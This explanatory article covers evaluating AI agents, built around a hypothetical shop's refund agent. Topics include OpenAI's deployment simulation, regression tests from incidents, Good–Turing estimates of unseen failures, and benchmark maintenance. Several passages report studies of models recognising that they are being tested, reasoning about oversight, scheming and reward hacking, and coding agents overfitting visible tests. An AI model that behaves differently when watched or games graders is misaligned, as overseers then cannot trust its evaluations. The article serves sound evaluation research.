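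Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they removed identifying information. The median error across all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate was 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

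For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before they looked at the results. The forecasts in their main analysis were therefore all made before the researchers saw the results, but not all were made before the release, although OpenAI's description of them as pre-registered might suggest that they were.

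The registered tests gave mixed results. The simplest rival forecast was that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.2. The simulation beat this forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but not on average (p = 0.66), so the researchers found no support for their main hypothesis. A forecast of no change was hard to beat because many rates barely changed between the two models. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

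The other rival method uses challenging prompts, which are real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. OpenAI already used these in its safety tests. The simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates better than this method did for six of nine kinds of prohibited content (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this result as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the rival forecasts after seeing the results.

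They also compared how often each method predicted whether a rate would rise or fall. The widely quoted result, 92% against 54%, pools three releases and covers only large changes:

| Change in the actual rate | Cases | Simulation right | Challenging prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of at least 1.5 | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

Challenging prompts failed to predict six of the large changes. Three of those misses were ties, all on extremist content, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so the method predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation predicted nine of the ten large changes correctly and challenging prompts predicted seven. Developers can't know before release which rates will change a lot, so the figures for all 27 cases are a fairer guide to how much to trust the next forecast. But large changes matter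 most when deciding whether to release a model, and the simulation was clearly better at predicting them.

### Whether the model can tell it is a test

Real conversations also contain fewer clues that the model is being tested. To measure this, Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each conversation came from real use or a test. They also searched the tested copy's reasoning for remarks about being in a safety test and for thoughts about how people or graders might judge its behaviour.

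| Source | Classed as a test | Reasoning mentions a safety test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the grader) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
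| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

By all three measures, simulated conversations were much closer to real use than conventional tests were. The classifier mostly relied on obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". It identified nearly all the mathematics problems as tests, but the model rarely thought about oversight while solving them.

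The comparison favours the simulation in one respect, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had started itself. A new model would see earlier replies in another model's style, which might reveal the simulation. The shop could run a similar check by mixing its test cases with real conversations and asking a language model to tell them apart. If the model succeeds every time, the shop may learn from its explanations which names or order numbers to change.

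### Simulating the tools as well

An agent's next reply may include dozens of tool calls to systems that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tools' responses.

The researchers used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with the coding agent Codex. GPT-5.5 continued work that GPT-5.4 had begun, while GPT-5.4 simulated the tools' responses. To make these responses realistic, the researchers gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only access to network services. They then gave a judge, also built on GPT-5.4, one real and one simulated continuation and asked it to pick the real one. It mistakenly picked the simulated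 one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, about what guessing would produce.

That result shows only that the judge couldn't tell the two apart, not that the tools responded correctly. A plausible but wrong order record would also pass. The simulator and the judge were the same model, so they may have the same weaknesses. GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates when replaying its own earlier work and in real use, which is better evidence. The paper gives forecasts for GPT-5.5 but no actual rates to compare them with.

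Simulated tools may also fail less often than real ones. The original conversation helps the simulator reproduce a real outage only if the new model makes similar calls. If the calls differ, the simulator has to invent the response, and because it is a language model, it may well return a success where the live service would have timed out or silently ignored a filter. A developer can reduce this problem by deliberately adding faults, as AgentCheck does.

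### What old conversations leave out

If the shop starts selling garden furniture or gives the agent a tool for booking collections, last month's conversations won't include requests about either. Williams and colleagues tested their method on successive GPT-5 models in the same product, and warn against assuming that it would still work after a large change in what a model can do. Their filters also left out business accounts and any conversation with an attached file, so testing a refund agent on a similar sample would not show how it handles a photo of a cracked kettle.

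The customer in an old conversation can't react to a new answer either. Suppose the old agent approved the refund and the customer replied, "Thanks, when will it arrive?" If the new agent asks for a photo instead, that reply no longer makes sense. Deployment Simulation avoids the problem by stopping after one response, so it can't show whether the customer would send the photo, argue or give up. In early experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the ChatGPT forecasts, but it may matter more for an agent that must finish a task over several messages. A simulated customer could continue the conversation but might be more cooperative than a real one.

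OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and recommends deliberately hostile tests for rare but serious risks.

People outside the company can't see its private conversations. To find out how much this matters, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, up from 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. With the public data, they still correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in 64% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. Outsiders also can't see the model's private reasoning, which the graders normally read when checking for misbehaviour such as lying about tools. Without it, the average error on WildChat was a factor of 3.1 instead of 2.5, though the difference could be due to chance.

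These results are for chat, and outsiders have no equivalent collection of refund conversations with the matching orders and payments. A shop launching its first agent has no agent logs, so it could start from customers' past emails to its staff, though people may write differently once they know a machine will answer.

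## Adding tests as failures are found

No list of test conditions written before release will be complete, so some tests have to come from failures in production. Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle writes again to say they received $80 instead of $40. Turning the incident into a test that would catch the same failure takes longer than correcting the accounts, which takes a minute.

### From the double refund to a test

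Krentsel and colleagues advise a team to preserve the evidence first. Here that means the customer's messages, the agent's instructions, the versions of the model and harness, and every tool response with its timestamp. The shop also needs the payment service's record, which lists two refunds of $40, because the transcript omits any retries that a client library made on its own.

The developer then tries to reproduce the failure with a $120 order in a test payment account, where the test service issues the refund but drops its reply. Suppose the agent refunds the order twice in 9 of 20 runs. If it never did, the developer would have left out some condition that mattered, and any fix would be a guess.

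The next step is to find the cause of the failure. Wu, whose personal assistant invented the platform crisis, requires a written causal chain before anyone changes the code. One reason is that an AI coding assistant helps maintain the system and can quickly match a symptom to a plausible fix. One problem went through five fixes when it only needed a copy of one file.

Wu's procedure also includes finding out why the failure happened now and not earlier. In the refund case, four conditions coincided: the reply was lost, the refund was partial, the order was large enough to cover both payments, and the two requests did not share an idempotency key. The developer can confirm that each condition was necessary by changing one at a time and checking that the second payment no longer occurs.

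The developer can now write a test that passes if the payment record contains exactly one refund of $40 and the agent tells the customer the right amount. A grader that read only the final message would pass most double refunds, since the agent usually reports only one. Before fixing anything, the developer runs the test to check that it fails. They then change the harness to create and store a key for each refund and send it with every attempt, and run the test again.

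With a failure rate of 45%, 20 clean runs are convincing. If the agent had paid twice in only 10% of runs, the developer would need 29 clean runs to keep the chance of a lucky pass below 5%.

So far only the agent has changed. Krentsel and colleagues would also ask whether the requirements, the environment model or the evaluator contributed to the failure, and here all three did. The written policy should require one payment per approved claim, the test payment service should be able to simulate lost replies, and the graders of other refund tests should also count payments. Krentsel and colleagues recommend releasing the new version gradually, with a condition for stopping the release and a tested recovery procedure.

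### Why one replay is not enough

Suppose the developer had instead added an instruction never to repeat a refund after a timeout, or a rule in the harness that blocks a second refund of the same amount on the same order within an hour. With either fix, a replay of the incident would pass every time, but the agent would fail in some similar cases.

| Variant | Correct result | Narrow fix that it exposes |
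|---|---|---|
| The request never reaches the payment service | One refund, after a retry | Never retry after a timeout |
| The agent restarts and retries two hours later | One refund | Block repeats for an hour |
| Two $5 mugs in one order arrive broken | Two refunds | Block repeats of the same amount |
| The service loses its reply to a $30 store credit | One credit | Add a key to the refund tool only |
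| Nothing goes wrong | One refund, with no help from staff | Send every refund to a person |

Several of these variants check that the agent still acts when it should. Anthropic recommends testing both when an agent should act and when it shouldn't, a lesson it learned while building tests for web search. If developers test an agent only on questions that need a search, it may end up searching for almost everything.

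A developer who can see all five variants can write a special case for each. Krentsel and colleagues therefore advise keeping some inputs out of development and using them only in the final evaluation. A colleague could hold back the mugs and the store credit until the developer considers the fix finished. Withholding whole conditions like these is better than withholding new wordings of the kettle complaint, which any of the narrow fixes would handle. If the fix fails on a withheld variant and the developer uses that variant to improve it, the variant becomes a development test and the colleague has to write another. The precaution matters more when a coding agent makes the fix, because the agent can revise its code against the visible tests hundreds of times.

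The variants then join the permanent suite. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures a good start, and suggests taking them from the bug tracker and the support queue, starting with the failures that affect users most. It separates regression tests, which an agent should pass nearly every time, from capability tests, which cover tasks the agent still struggles with. Once the agent passes a capability test reliably, the test can "graduate" to the regression suite.

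### What the checks in Wu's system prevented

By June 2026, Wu's assistant had 827 automated governance checks in addition to its unit tests. For example, they check whether every job in the register is actually on the schedule. During the study, Wu reviewed whether the checks in place at the time of each of the first 15 incidents could have caught it, and whether the checks added afterwards would stop it from recurring.

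| Finding | Incidents (of 15) |
|---|---|
| Existing checks could have prevented the incident | 0 |
| Existing checks could have given a partial warning | 2 |
| Nobody had thought of checking that aspect of the system | 12 |
| Later checks were at least half effective against a recurrence | 13 (87%) |

Wu concludes that such checks stop old failures from returning but do not predict new ones. The 0% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because Wu collected only incidents in which every automatic indicator stayed green, so a failure that the checks had prevented could not have entered the sample. The 87% is Wu's judgement of what the new checks would do, not a count of recurrences they blocked. The 12 incidents that nobody had thought to check for are more informative, because more checks of the existing kinds would not have caught them.

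A person caught about 70% of the silent failures by reading what the assistant had sent and noticing, for example, that a digest seemed shallow or that the previous day's analysis had never arrived. Wu now sets aside half an hour a week to read the output as a user would, with no coding allowed. The 70% is a rough figure from a single system whose operator is unusually attentive.

A shop can't rely on its customers in the same way. Each customer sees only one refund, and one who receives $80 instead of $40 may not complain. Staff would have to read a random sample of runs and compare the payments with the claims. A language model can help with the reading. Wu uses one to review the previous day's messages, and it has found real problems. But a fault in how it sampled the text also led it to report a complete message as truncated.

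### From a fix to a rule to a scanner

A test written for one incident covers only the part of the system where it occurred. Wu repaired a script that used a software module without importing it. Two days later, an automated tool introduced the same mistake into eight scripts. Each script had a safeguard that skipped any step that crashed, so the new code never ran, but every test passed.

To prevent this, Wu turns the lesson from a fix into a general rule, then writes a scanner, a program that searches the whole codebase for violations. The scanners run every day and whenever the code changes. By the end of the study there were 23 rules and 14 scanners. No failure covered by a scanner had recurred, and every failure that did recur had been fixed without its lesson being made into a general rule. But the study lasted only eight weeks, and the scanners existed for just part of that time, so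 they had few chances to miss anything.

Adding a key to the shop's refund tool fixes one failure. A more general rule might require a stored key on every tool call that pays, ships or credits something. A scanner could read the tools' definitions and block the release if one of those tools has no key. When the shop later adds a tool for sending replacement parts, the scanner would check it too, even if nobody remembered the kettle failure.

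Checks can fail silently, so Wu tests each new one by breaking the system on purpose and seeing whether the check reports it. Once, a new check reported nothing because the program that ran the checks looked for their code in one field of a configuration file, and 67 of them had it in a different field. For months the program had run those 67 checks as empty and recorded each as a pass. Some other checks searched the code for a phrase and found it in their own text.

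The refund developer can do the same by removing the key from a copy of the harness and confirming that the double-refund test fails again. Wu also staged 16 acts of sabotage, ten repeating known incidents and six testing suspected blind spots. The checks missed some of these at first and detected all 16 only after Wu added checks for the missed ones.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

The shop's test suite contains only the kinds of failure somebody has noticed, however well the shop maintains it. But the list of past failures contains some information about the kinds nobody has noticed yet. Alan Turing worked out how to extract that information while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

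Suppose each failure independently has probability p_i of being of kind i. After n failures, kind i is still unseen with probability (1 − p_i)^n. The expected chance that the next failure is of a new kind is therefore

U(n) = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n.

Let f₁ be the number of kinds seen exactly once. Kind i is among them with probability n · p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1), so the expected value of f₁ divided by n is

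E[f₁] / n = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1) = U(n − 1).

The Good–Turing estimate of U is f₁/n. Lee and Böhme (2024) explain in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* that this estimate is exactly right on average for a sample with one observation removed. With 40 failures, removing one changes U by less than a percentage point. The same result follows from imagining that any one of the n failures came last. It would have been of a new kind only if no other failure shared its kind, which is true of f₁ of them.

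Suppose the shop has recorded 40 failures of 13 kinds. Four common kinds account for 28 of them, three kinds occurred twice, and six occurred once. The chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about 6/40, or 15%. If the agent fails 100 times a day, about 15 of those failures are of kinds not on the list. A related formula by Chao gives an approximate lower limit on the number of unseen kinds, f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. Here that is 36/6, so at least six more kinds probably remain.

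Forty failures are too few for a precise estimate. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the estimate's mean squared error is about 0.61/n in the worst case, which means a typical error of 12 percentage points when n is 40. The true figure could easily be 5% or 25%.

### When the estimate misleads

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies these methods to fuzzing, in which a program runs software on many generated inputs. An ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest can estimate how likely the next one is to belong to a new species. Böhme treats each test input as an insect and each path through the software as a species. In experiments totaling 8.2 months of fuzzing on six programs, the estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew.

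Estimates of the chance that the next input will be of a new kind can be useful even when no input has exposed an error. Any input that would expose one must then be of a kind not yet seen, so the chance of a new kind is an upper limit on the chance of an error. The limit covers only inputs the fuzzer can generate and errors the checking software can detect.

The method also assumes that the probabilities stay roughly constant. Ten minutes into one fuzzing campaign, the tests had run 70.5% of a program's statements, and the forecast for five minutes later, based on rarely executed statements, was 71.7%. The actual figure was 83.3%, because the fuzzer concentrates on variations of inputs that have reached new code. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias and propose estimators that allow for it. Developers who write tests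 similar to the latest incident create a similar bias, so the failures they find that way should not be included in the shop's count of 40.

Undetected failures distort the estimate much more. Suppose that for every failure on the shop's list there is a silent one that nobody noticed, always of a kind missing from the list. The true chance that the next failure is of an unlisted kind is then

0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 1 = 57.5%,

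but the calculation from the 40 recorded failures still gives 15%.

Fixing the agent changes the probabilities too. If the developer eliminates the four common kinds, failures drop from about 100 a day to about 30. The 15 daily failures of unseen kinds remain and now make up half the total. The agent has improved, but a developer who keeps seeing unfamiliar failures may well conclude that it has got worse. Wu noticed something similar. Silent failures kept appearing at a roughly constant rate, each in a new form, while defences against the old ones accumulated. After a model update or a change in what customers ask, the developer has to start the count again.

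The estimate also depends on how the shop sorts failures into kinds. It would be 100% if staff treated every differently worded complaint as a separate kind, since all 40 would be unique, and close to zero if they used only "payment" and "other". A practical rule is to count two failures as the same kind if the same fix would prevent both.

A developer who recalculates after every failure and stops testing when the estimate looks low will tend to stop when it happens to be too low. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, avoid this problem with an upper bound that remains valid however often the developer checks it. They tried it on 5,001 real coding-agent sessions, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds with the help of a language model. The chance that the next session would contain a new kind of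 failure began at about 15%. On average, the method needed 3,045 sessions to show that this chance had fallen below 10%, partly because the kinds were so narrow, with no more than about two failed sessions for each.

Checking every session carefully for failures takes a lot of work. An automatic judge takes less, but if it misses failures, the unseen risk looks smaller than it is. Li and colleagues correct for this by checking a random share of the judge's verdicts. In their experiment, this cut the number of carefully checked sessions from 3,045 to 896, but the agent had to complete 8,943 sessions in all. They can also reweight the results if the mix of tasks in the tests differs from that in production by a known amount. The bound doesn't account for severity, so an unseen failure that sends a stranger $4,000 counts the same as one that misspells a name.

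### The cost of running everything again

If each of the 13 kinds of failure leads to six tests, running all 78 tests 20 times takes 1,560 runs. At the prices Bhardwaj gives, that costs about $47 with a cheap agent and between $7,800 and $23,400 with complex runs on a leading model. Few teams would pay the higher price after every change, but they could run a few tests each time and the full suite before a release or a model update.

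Random variation causes more false alarms as the suite grows. If the agent passes each test 98% of the time and the developer runs each one once, at least one of the 78 will fail in 79% of attempts, even though nothing has changed. Developers soon learn to ignore alarms like that. If they instead run each test 20 times and investigate only when four or more runs fail, the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the suite drops to about 5%. But this also makes the suite less sensitive, since a test whose success rate has fallen from 98% to 90% would trigger the alarm only 13% of the time. The double-refund test needs a stricter rule because the key comes from ordinary code, which should work every time. Even one double payment in 20 runs is reason to investigate.

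Some failures are caused by the test or the machine running it rather than the agent. Anthropic points out that a test machine running short of memory can make many runs fail together, and these failures then count as one piece of evidence. It also advises suspecting the test when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where one grader rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991 and further digits. After Anthropic corrected such faults and switched to a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

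At the other extreme, a suite that the agent always passes is saturated, so it can reveal a decline but not an improvement. The code-review company Qodo was unimpressed by Opus 4.5 until it built longer and more complex tests, because its existing ones had missed the gains. A regression suite should be close to saturation, so the shop also needs some harder tasks if it wants to compare new models.

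### Tests that go out of date

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out on a computer's command line. Before release, its developers had people and language models review the tasks, and they looked for ways to cheat. Within months, users had filed more than 50 reports of defects. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark and found that 28 tasks needed repair. The corrected version is Terminal-Bench 2.1.

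| Defect | Share of the 28 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions and the grader disagreed | 57% | The grader required a database file to stay identical, but the instructions did not mention this |
| Drift: something outside the task had changed | 43% | A software package, public service or website was no longer the same |
| The test environment was inadequate | 29% | A correct solution ran out of memory or disk space |

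Some tasks had more than one defect. The 43% is a share of the faulty tasks, so drift affected 12 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, or 13%. That is still a lot for a few months, and those tasks may have been sound at release.

The repairs changed the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points. Some agents moved up or down by as many as three places, but the overall ranking stayed much the same. Five tasks accounted for most of the change. Agents had passed each of them at most 15% of the time, but passed more than half the time once the grader accepted valid solutions. The two weakest agents' scores fell because some repairs made tasks stricter.

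Time limits also affected the results. More than half of the failed attempts on the new version ran out of time. With GPT-5.4 as the model, the Codex harness beat another harness by about 20 points under the standard limits, but most of that lead disappeared when both had 32 times as long. A shop that sets a two-minute limit in its tests and none in production would be testing speed as well as correctness.

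People who repair tests can make the same mistake as people who repair agents. Buchanan and colleagues found that some proposed repairs clarified the task, while others only loosened the grader enough to stop the complaint. They used AI agents to look for defects but left the decisions to human maintainers. That was wise, because only 57% of the tasks the agents flagged were among the 28 that were repaired, and the agents missed 29% of those 28. Even these figures may overstate the agents' accuracy, because the agents helped compile the list of repairs.

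The cheaper models they tried as auditors often disagreed about which tasks had drifted. A simpler check worked better. The maintainers can regularly run each task's reference solution, which is known to be correct, and investigate if it stops passing.

Besides running this check, someone has to compare the refund suite's mock payment service with the live one from time to time. If the live service changes the format of its replies but the mock still returns the old format, the reference solution will keep passing. The expected answers also need updating whenever the refund policy changes. Otherwise, a developer who trusts the suite might change an agent that is already applying the new policy correctly.

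Anthropic found it best to have a dedicated team maintain the test software while the people closest to the product write most of the tasks. In a small shop, whoever changes the refund policy could also update its tests. Wu recommends trying to retire an equivalent safeguard before adding a new one, so that safeguards don't keep accumulating. If the shop drops store credit, it can delete the test for duplicate credits. But it should keep the double-refund test even after two years without a failure, because someone may rewrite the harness and leave out the key.
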